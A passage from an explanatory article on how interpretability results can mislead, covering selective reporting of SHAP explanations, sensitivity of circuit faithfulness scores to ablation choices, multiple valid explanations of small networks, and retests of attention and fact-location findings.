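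In about a third of the datasets, none of the models more accurate than the baseline displaced its top feature, so an analyst with only an hour would have failed to displace it. In a similar share, almost every more accurate model displaced it. The baseline's explanation was the unusual one in those datasets, and an analyst who simply reported the most accurate model would probably have displaced the feature too. The opportunity for selective reporting is greatest in the remaining datasets, where accurate models gave conflicting explanations.

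Even when a feature's importance is hard to change, an analyst may still be able to change the apparent direction of its effect. In data on heart disease, the three most important features kept roughly the same importance in most models. But the apparent direction of the effect of height, one of the more important features, depended on which model the analyst chose. Some models more accurate than the baseline linked greater height to less heart disease, while others, including the baseline, showed the opposite or no clear trend.

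#### Searching for the explanation

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues set the software to search for models with both high accuracy and low importance for a chosen feature. They did this for the four most important features in each dataset, 92 in total, and ran each search for 12 hours. One version of the search chose its next model at random, and the other used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to guess which models might be better.

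They report that Bayesian optimisation was on average three times faster than random search for most features. Where Bayesian optimisation did better, it matched the random search's best result about 3 hours earlier on average. Where random search did better, its average lead was about 55 minutes. The threefold figure seems to be the ratio of these two averages. If so, it compares the sizes of the leads and does not mean that Bayesian optimisation needs a third of the time. For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a model that was accurate enough and gave the desired explanation.

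The guided search could also stop as soon as it succeeded. In 15 of the 23 datasets, it pushed the top feature out of the top three within an hour. In 14 of these it took less than six minutes, and the quickest took three seconds. Sharma and colleagues describe this as about ten times faster than picking afterwards, but much of the speedup comes from not waiting for a fixed one-hour search to finish.

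Manipulation depends on overlap between features. If two features carry much the same information, a model can rely on either one without losing accuracy, and the explanation credits whichever one it uses. Sharma and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data, and they state that if all the features are independent, nobody can change the SHAP values without changing the accuracy. A reader with access to the data could therefore look for features that overlap with the one in question, or train many models and see whether the published explanation is unusual.

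These experiments show that X-hacking is feasible with ordinary software, but not how often researchers do it. Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of it outside their own experiments. The requirement that a model beat a default random forest is also fairly lenient. A reviewer who asked for the most accurate model found would leave the analyst much less room to choose among models.

### How ablation choices change a circuit's score

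Researchers who study circuits have similar freedom, even when they all use the same model. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) retained 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit in other ways. Some reasonable methods gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's did, while others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it favored the wrong name.

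Testing a circuit by ablation requires at least six choices: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths; what value to insert; which words to intervene at; whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one; and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same combination of choices.

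For the IOI circuit, three of these choices had clear effects:

- Ablating connections gave substantially higher scores than ablating whole components.
- Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average over many sentences.
- Ablating at every word gave lower scores than leaving the circuit's components intact at the words where Wang and colleagues said they mattered.

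Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those words, which fits the description best, the typical score was well above 100%. This is a bad sign, because a faithful circuit should perform the same as the model, not better.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model favours the correct name by 4 points on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit favours it by 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which here gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real data. For a few sentences, the circuit's score was tens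 of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model gives the two names nearly equal scores and the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

The first method hides this variation because a circuit that is far too strong on some sentences and far too weak on others can still score close to 100% on average. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

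They found the same sensitivity in two other published circuits. One helps a small model complete the documentation of a computer program, and it also scored much better when averages replaced the activations of everything outside it. The other helps a model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time with averages, but the circuit was right 0% of the time with activations from a sentence about another athlete, because that athlete always played a different sport and the ablation supplied a wrong answer. The researchers who described that circuit were only trying to find where the model recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't refute them.

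Many of these choices have no single correct option, because a different choice changes the question being studied. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny network compiled from a known program. The network computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only information about each letter's position. If the analyst sets that connection to zero, the information is lost, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the analyst instead substitutes activations from another input, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection can be left out.

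This had distorted an earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits. Researchers had scored the methods against the circuit that is correct for zeroing, although the methods used or approximated substitution from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the correct circuit for substitution, and adapted two of them to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

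### Thousands of specifications for one circuit

Miller and colleagues mostly tested circuits that others had already found. If analysts make different choices while searching, they may also find different circuits, as Méloux and colleagues observed when they changed several settings at once. In the August 2026 preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale measured how often such differences would change an analyst's written conclusion.

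Mahale is concerned with regulation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, which under Annex IV includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. The passages that Mahale quotes do not require anyone to file a circuit. A circuit filed anyway would be poor evidence if a second competent analyst with the same tools would have filed a contradictory account.

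The study used GPT-2 small, the IOI task and the software that Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What the search for a circuit optimises | 7 |
| How to ablate | 7 |
| How to corrupt the sentences | 4 |
| How to score the circuit | 4 |
| Where to set the threshold for its size | 3 |
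| Which version of the prompts to use | 2 |
| Which seed to use for sampling prompts | 5 |

Two of the ablation methods don't use corrupted sentences, so there are 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. The full plan had 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One of the seven search options crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold rule, so 7,561 specifications produced a claim. Mahale had preregistered the plan and the criteria for success.

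A fixed computer program converted each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour mainly takes place (early, middle or late layers) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different claims. If a claim has a share *p* of the specifications, two random draws both produce it with a probability of about *p*². Adding up these squares gives the probability that the two claims agree, and the flip rate is the remainder:

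flip rate = 1 − Σ *p*²

| Claim | Share (*p*) | *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 0.4109 | 0.1688 |
| Late layers, sparse | 0.2848 | 0.0811 |
| Late layers, moderate | 0.0869 | 0.0076 |
| Late layers, distributed | 0.0647 | 0.0042 |
| Early layers, sparse | 0.0631 | 0.0040 |
| Middle layers, moderate | 0.0374 | 0.0014 |
| Middle layers, sparse | 0.0356 | 0.0013 |
| Middle layers, distributed | 0.0119 | 0.0001 |
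| Early layers, moderate | 0.0048 | 0.0000 |

The squares sum to 0.2685, so the flip rate is 0.7315. Mahale's published figure is slightly higher, at 73.2%, because the exact formula excludes drawing the same specification twice. With nine possible claims, the maximum rate is 1 − 1/9, or about 89%. The two most common claims contradict each other, since one places the behaviour in early layers and the other in late layers.

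Mahale proposes that a claim should be filed only if at least 80% of the reasonable specifications support it, or 90% or 95% under a stricter standard. The most common claim had the support of 41%. Even the simplest version of the claim, which allows only two possible statements for a person affected by a decision, reached 73%.

#### Removing sources of disagreement

Fixing how circuits are scored reduced the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%. Fixing any one of the other choices left it at 70% or more, and fixing the seed made almost no difference. Ablation and corruption together had by far the largest effect on circuit size, but fixing the ablation method lowered the flip rate only to 70.1%.

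Part of the disagreement is about circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Someone might reasonably regard a small circuit as the core of a larger one. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and recorded only the layers, the flip rate was 57.3%. When Mahale also compared only circuits with the same number of connections, it was 27.1%.

Most of the pairs of equal size come from two extremes, and that last figure, 27.1%, describes neither very well. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always produced the same claim, but this isn't informative, because a random set of that size touches every component in the model and always produces the same claim too. Among circuits with only 10 connections, 45% of pairs disagreed.

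The discovered circuits were still more consistent than random sets of connections of the same size. For claims that mention both layers and size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random sets, so the search found something real about the model. Without the adjustment for size, the discovered circuits had looked less consistent than random ones, which Mahale warns was an artefact of comparing circuits of different sizes.

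#### How far the result can be trusted

The result depends on whether a competent analyst would defend all 7,561 specifications. Accuracy on the task ranged from about 51% for the smallest circuits, which is hardly better than guessing between two names, to 95% for the largest. A third of the specifications produced circuits with only 10 connections, and a careful analyst would probably reject many of these. Mahale took each option from published work, but options that are reasonable individually can still produce a useless circuit when combined.

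*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) describes a similar problem in the social sciences. It re-examined three well-known multiverse analyses and found that the apparent instability of one came from specifications there was no good reason to include. A similar check that kept only circuits that perform the task well might lower Mahale's flip rate considerably, but it might also leave mostly large circuits, which agree for uninteresting reasons.

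The threshold rule rejected 78% of the specifications that scored a circuit by how well it works alone, but only 0.3% of those that scored it by how much damage its removal causes. The second group makes up 52% of the remaining specifications, compared with 25% of the planned ones. Mahale disclosed this imbalance but did not correct for it, so the 73.2% partly reflects which specifications passed the threshold.

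The circuits themselves had a median overlap of only 4%, but in about 18% of pairs, one circuit had 10 connections and the other had 10,000, so their overlap could not exceed 10/10,000, or 0.1%. A small overlap would also matter less if different circuits implemented the same mechanism, which is possible. Mahale found that two circuits got the same sentences right hardly more often than chance would predict given their accuracy. This is evidence against a shared mechanism here, but circuits that are close to guessing would show the same pattern.

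Disagreement between specifications can be useful if an analyst reports it. In *The Parliament in the Model*, Parekh searches for a circuit under many settings and keeps only the connections that appear in more than half of them. This removes connections that depend on an unusual setting, but a connection can also recur because all the settings share a fault.

Mahale worked alone and studied one model, GPT-2 small, on one task. That model is very different from a high-risk commercial system, and the flip rate could be higher or lower in a larger model. Mahale has published a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, with criteria for a failed replication, but had not carried it out when the preprint appeared.

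## Different explanations that fit the same network

Larger samples and agreed settings would remove much of the disagreement described so far. But they can't resolve non-identifiability, because each new sample will support all the incompatible explanations that already fit. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value.

### A network with two redundant paths

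*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input X, which is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1 (an OR gate), so it always equals X.

If a researcher sets A to 0, the output doesn't change because B still carries the input. Setting B to 0 instead also changes nothing. A researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both keeps the output at 0 whatever the input.

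Searching for a circuit by ablating everything outside it gives the opposite problem. A alone, B alone, and the two together each reproduce the output perfectly. The researcher can't use more data to choose between these three circuits, because there are only two possible inputs and both have already been tried. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both components but leaves a tie between A and B, which no rule that treats the two components alike can break.

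A different experiment, forcing one component to 1, shows which circuit is correct. If the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit with only B predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result.

Here the researcher knows where the redundant paths are. Large models also have redundancy. In GPT-2 small, for example, other heads take over when the Name Mover Heads are ablated. But two paths may be redundant for some inputs and not for others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

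### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates non-identifiability from three other problems that researchers often group with it under the name "fragility":

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample, seed or settings, or the researcher has not corrected for many tests | Two runs of LIME select different features | More data, repeated runs, statistical corrections |
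| Poor fit (misspecification) | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the network badly | A model with a few features stands in for a complicated network | A different kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | A alone or B alone in the OR network | New kinds of intervention, or fewer permitted explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | A probe can read sentiment from the activations, and the researcher claims that the network computes it | Random-network baselines, or a direct test of the claim |

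A single result can fail in more than one way. The probe on a random BERT, for example, had both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Non-identifiability can also look like estimation error, because when many explanations fit equally well, a small change in the settings may move the search from one to another.

The paper distinguishes two sources of non-identifiability. Probes, attribution methods and SAEs mainly suffer from underspecification, where many different models fit the same observations. Researchers can reduce this problem by restricting the permitted explanations, for example by allowing only simple probes. Circuit methods mainly suffer from overdetermination, where the network has several paths that are each sufficient, as in the OR example. In that case, researchers need more informative interventions.

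### Defining the task

Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on what the researcher asks of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore defines an interpretability task by three choices:

- the queries an explanation must answer, and how much weight each one has (for example, "What is the output if A is forced to 1?")
- the admissible explanations, such as all possible circuits or all simple probes
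- an error measure, which compares the explanation's prediction with what the network does

The error of an explanation *e* is then its average over the queries *q*:

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(network's result for *q*, prediction of *e* for *q*)

where *D* is the error measure. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

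The table applies this to the OR network, assuming the inputs 0 and 1 are equally likely. The last column gives equal weight to the normal output, the output with A forced to 1, and the output with B forced to 1.

| Circuit | Error on normal outputs | Error with forced values included |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1/6 |
| B only | 0 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 5/6 |

The circuit with only A makes a mistake when B is forced to 1 and X is 0. This happens on half the inputs for a third of the queries, so its error rate is 1/6. If at least one explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can reduce the number of perfect explanations but removing them can't, so a researcher can't make an explanation unique by testing it on fewer queries.

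When a task isn't identifiable, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits. A researcher who had studied only normal outputs would report that either path is sufficient, without choosing one. Under this definition, researchers can still choose a task that favours a particular explanation, but readers can see the choice. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

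### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations that pass the usual tests. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

A network can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Alternatively, it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. An explanation has to state which gates the network uses and which neurons implement them.

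Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues imitated this by testing every possible circuit, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed every consistent way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, getting 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The number is large partly because a neuron's activation is continuous, while a logic gate's output is 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if the researcher counts anything above 0.2 as 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.6. Either label may be consistent with the rest of the circuit.

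Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, they patch in those neurons' values from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, and both achieved perfect accuracy in the same network. The algorithms could be matched to the neurons in 159 ways in total, not counting redundant matches.

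The number of valid explanations increased with the size of the network. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation.

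The counts are lower bounds because the search in these experiments skipped circuits that contained most of the network. But they also overstate how many different explanations there are, because a circuit with a superfluous connection counts separately from the same circuit without it, and two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues found only 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR, so many of the 45,543 explanations probably share the same logic.

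It is unclear how far the result applies to larger models. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each, though the decrease stopped at about four gates. This suggests that models trained on many tasks may be less ambiguous. But the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit, but the team could not check whether they do. They accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

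They also question whether science always needs a single explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying entities but predict the same results. Rival explanations of a network are comparable to these formulations only if they agree about every possible intervention. The explanations "A alone" and "B alone" disagree about some interventions, so an experiment can refute them.

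### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that some circuits that look different may carry out the same mechanism. According to Mahale's summary, they kept the task fixed, varied the statistical properties of the inputs, and found structurally different circuits that implemented the same computation. They call this "phantom specialisation".

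In the OR network, A and B are different components, but each copies the input. Someone who only wants to know what the network computes could treat the two circuits as one explanation, but someone who plans to edit the network could not, because changing A from 1 to 0 doesn't change the output while B still works.

By contrast, the circuits in Mahale's study agreed on individual sentences barely more often than chance. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Bayat Makou's team varied the inputs, while Mahale mainly varied the analyst's choices.

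### How small networks learn group multiplication

Researchers have also published rival explanations of the same network without setting out to find them. The network has one hidden layer, and its task comes from group theory, a branch of mathematics. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects, for example, form a group, in which multiplying two rearrangements means carrying out one and then the other. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the result, which is always one of the 120. During training it first memorises the examples, and only much later begins to get new ones right.

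#### The matrix explanation

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. In this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer, and the correct answer gets the highest score.

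They offered four kinds of evidence:

- **Output scores.** The formula accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores, using just two of the possible sets of matrices. When the researchers replaced the scores with this approximation, the network's loss (a measure of its error) fell by 70%.
- **Input and output weights.** The same two sets accounted for almost all the variation in the weights that encode the inputs, and about 94% in those that produce the output.
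- **Hidden layer.** The researchers could recover the product matrices from the activations almost exactly.
- **Ablation.** Removing the part of the activations associated with the larger product matrix raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Random guessing among 120 answers gives about 4.79.

Chughtai and colleagues found similar evidence in networks trained on seven different groups, although the sets of matrices varied with the random seed.

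#### The coset explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up but proposed that the network instead sorts rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset, for example, contains all the rearrangements that move an object from place 5 to place 1. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each combination of starting and ending place, and the ones a rearrangement belongs to identify it completely.

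Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves an object from place 5 to place 1. One input moves the object from place 5 to an intermediate place, and the other moves an object from some place to place 1. The object from place 5 ends up in place 1 only if those two places are the same.

The network can test this with addition. It gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then adds one place's value to the negative of the other's. If both are place 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If one is place 2 and the other is place 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron activates and the network can rule out every answer in that coset. The neuron outputs zero when the sum is negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed detects negative sums.

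The activations supported this. In more than 99.2% of neurons, grouping the inputs by coset reduced the variation, usually to almost nothing. For rearrangements of five objects, removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Stander and colleagues then altered the networks in ways that should either preserve the cancellation or destroy it:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
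|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs' values | 100% |
| Make negative sums positive instead of setting them to zero | 100% |

The last change also reduced the loss, as the coset explanation predicts, because one neuron can then do the work of two.

#### Why the evidence fitted both

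The two explanations predict almost the same output scores. For the larger of the two sets of matrices, a possible answer's score is the number of objects it puts in the same place as the correct answer, minus one. The correct answer scores 4, and an answer that puts two objects in the right place scores 1. If the network instead counts the cosets that a possible answer shares with the correct one, the scores are 5 and 2. These scores are always 1 higher, so both methods rank the answers identically.

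Some of the internal evidence also fit both explanations. Stander and colleagues show that values depending only on a coset lie largely in the same part of activation space as particular matrices, so ablating that part ruins the network's performance whichever explanation is correct. As with a probe, recovering the product matrices from the activations doesn't prove that the network computed them by multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues looked for matrix look-up tables and matrix multiplication in the weights and found neither, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1.

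Their own evidence was stronger because it included interventions chosen to test specific predictions. The matrix explanation did not predict that the neurons would take so few distinct values, or that making negative sums positive would help. This counts against it as a complete account, but does not rule out a different explanation that uses matrices.

#### The unified explanation

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found such an explanation. The matrices from the first study appear in the network, but they act on a small, fixed set of vectors that resemble the corners of a regular shape. Each rearrangement shuffles these vectors among themselves. For rearrangements of four objects, one set forms a tetrahedron. For five objects, one set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

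This connects the two earlier explanations. All the rearrangements that move one given corner to another form a coset, so a neuron that responds to a corner's position has the same value for every rearrangement in a coset. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed the matrices, and Stander and colleagues had noticed the cosets, but neither group had noticed the set of vectors.

The unified explanation also accounts for two of the interventions in the table. Each neuron measures the corners along some direction. Wu and colleagues prove that, for certain sets of matrices, the correct answer gets the highest score whatever that direction is. Reversing the signs of both inputs only reverses the direction, and making negative sums positive adds the scores for the two opposite directions. The correct answer should still get the highest score in both cases, so these results don't favour cosets over the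 unified explanation.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation, then calculates how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the others and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must also give the correct answer. If the explanation is bad, the guaranteed minimum is lower, but it still holds.

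Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give the exact accuracy, so the explanation is only useful here if it saves time. The program was three times as fast and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. The team could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

This is good evidence that the unified explanation captures more of the computation, at least in those 45% of networks. The comparison with the earlier explanations is less certain, since someone else might turn them into better programs. A guarantee also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, because a different explanation could support an equally good guarantee.

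*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the two earlier studies as partly correct but impossible to compare because of their methods. Stander and colleagues had copied the other study's set-up, but the two teams analysed the same kind of network differently, and much of what they measured could not distinguish their explanations. Both papers had passed peer review.

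### Interventions that activate a dormant path

An intervention can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. In subspace patching, a researcher replaces only part of a component's activations, such as their value along one direction. Makelov and others warned in 2023 that this can activate a dormant path that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour, and so mislead researchers about the mechanism.

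An invented network shows how this could happen. The input is 1 or −1. The network copies it to two numbers, *w* and *u*, but no later part of the network uses *u*. A third number, *v*, is always 0 when the network runs normally. The output is *w* + 2*v*, so *w* alone determines it, and it equals the input.

A researcher now runs the network on the input 1 and patches in the average of *u* and *v* from a run on −1, leaving the difference between them unchanged:

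| Run | *u* | *v* | Average of *u* and *v* | *w* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Input −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 1, with the average patched | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The patch used the copy in *u*, which the network does not read, to switch on *v*. The patched output is exactly what the other input would have produced, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network relies on the average of *u* and *v*.

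In 2024, a different Wu and colleagues replied in defence of distributed alignment search, their method for finding such directions automatically. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued, among other things, that the resulting explanation is still useful because it lets researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that stating what the explanation is for resolves the debate.

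For the invented network, both sides would be partly right. Patching the average controls the output but doesn't show how the network normally produces that output. The researcher would still have to state the purpose precisely, because success with one manipulation doesn't guarantee success with another. For example, setting *u* and *v* to zero to stop the network from responding to its input would not change the output.

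## Three published findings that were tested again

A retest can confirm a published finding's data but undermine its interpretation. Researchers have retested three well-known claims about neural networks: that attention weights explain a model's predictions, that a language model stores facts in particular layers, and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find readable concepts that people can use to steer a model. In each case, later researchers mostly obtained the same kind of data but disagreed about what it meant.

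### Attention weights as explanations

In the late 2010s, many text classifiers used an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. An attention layer then gave each word a weight, and the classifier based its prediction on the weighted average of the vectors:

*h* = Σ αₜ *h*ₜ

Here *h*ₜ is the vector for word *t* and αₜ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so they are easy to display as a heat map over the text. Researchers often treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

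Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Their tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records, answering questions about a text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

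The first test compared the attention weights with gradients and with a leave-one-out measure, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated rankings. On film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.44. If there are no ties, this means the two rankings put 72% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On messages about baseball or hockey, the averages for the two topics were only 0.07 and 0.21.

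Agreement was much higher with a simpler model that processes each word separately than with the LSTM, with τ at about 0.67 for film reviews and above 0.7 for the sports messages. A likely reason is that an LSTM's vector for one word also carries information about the words around it. A high weight on "a" in "what a waste" may therefore let the classifier use information about "waste".

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed but replaced its attention weights. In one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste" and put the probability that the review was positive at 0.01. They found a different set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same probability. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

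For example, suppose the vectors of three words contribute −4, −2 and −3 to a review's score, where negative numbers mean a bad review. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a score of −3, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The prediction is the same, even though the two heat maps highlight completely different words.

#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, first retrained the classifiers on six of the datasets. The retrained classifiers' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall if a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms, were within about 0.02 of the published ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found the comparison with other importance measures convincing, so they objected only to the second test.

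They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, after training. No trained model had produced those weights, and perhaps none could produce them consistently across a whole dataset. They also argued that attention might provide one of several possible explanations. If so, finding other weights that give the same prediction doesn't make the original ones meaningless.

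Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave every word the same weight to check whether the classifiers needed attention. On the two datasets of news and sports messages, this reduced the F1 score by less than 0.01. They dropped both datasets because manipulating attention reveals little about a model that performs almost as well without it.

They also retrained the classifiers with eight random seeds to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights were surprisingly stable for short sentences from film reviews. But for hospital records of patients without diabetes, they varied so much between seeds that the altered weights Jain and Wallace had found no longer looked unusual.

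Their most direct response was to train a rival model that had to produce unusual attention by itself. For each text, the training minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

The differences are between the rival and the original model, and λ sets how strongly the training rewards attention that differs from the original's. On all four remaining datasets, this training produced rivals that classified about as well as the originals but whose attention differed substantially, by an average of 0.41 to 0.51 on a measure with a maximum of 0.69. However, the attention weights were usually less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had constructed.

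Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful to another model. They trained a simple network that sees each word separately and can't choose its own weights, and supplied it with weights from elsewhere. The table gives its F1 scores:

| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights from the original LSTM | Weights from a rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
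| Film review sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than equal weights on every dataset. The rival weights did much worse than equal weights on the two film datasets but better on the two sets of hospital records. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter for the task. That is reasonable, but it differs from the claim Jain and Wallace had challenged, because weights can pick out informative words without showing which words the LSTM relied on. The rival for full film reviews classified as well as the original model (an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902), even though its weights worked poorly in the simple network.

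The original data held up, and both teams' results count against treating attention weights as the single faithful explanation of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the alternative weights they found should give pause to anyone who wants such an explanation. They defended a weaker use, in which the weights offer a plausible account of the prediction or a partial view of the model. The title *Attention is not Explanation* is too broad if it rules out that use.

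#### The present view

Later work has moved towards combining attention with other evidence. Serrano and Smith (2019) removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarises their finding that the attention weight multiplied by its gradient predicted a word's importance better than the weight alone. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises researchers to be extremely careful when drawing conclusions from attention patterns.

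Some researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses them to mark the sentences in a legal case that led a model to predict which statutes apply. It tests these explanations by removing the highest-scoring sentences and seeing whether the predictions change, which is better evidence than a heat map alone.

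The 2019 experiments mainly concerned LSTM classifiers, while current language models are transformers with many attention heads in each layer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested. For transformers, it recommends redistributing attention and testing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of how little the weights may reveal, using a language model that was told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the model gave the forbidden word 1.1% of its attention when it disobeyed and 1.2% when it obeyed, and "Do not" received 0.6% either way. The paper treats attention as a sign of where a model routes information, not of whether it uses that information.

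### Where a language model stores facts

Besides attention heads, each transformer layer contains an MLP, which processes each word's activations separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that MLPs in the middle layers store facts such as the location of the Space Needle.

Meng and colleagues drew their evidence from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The model normally completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model could no longer identify the subject reliably. They then restored the activations from the normal run at one word and one layer, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

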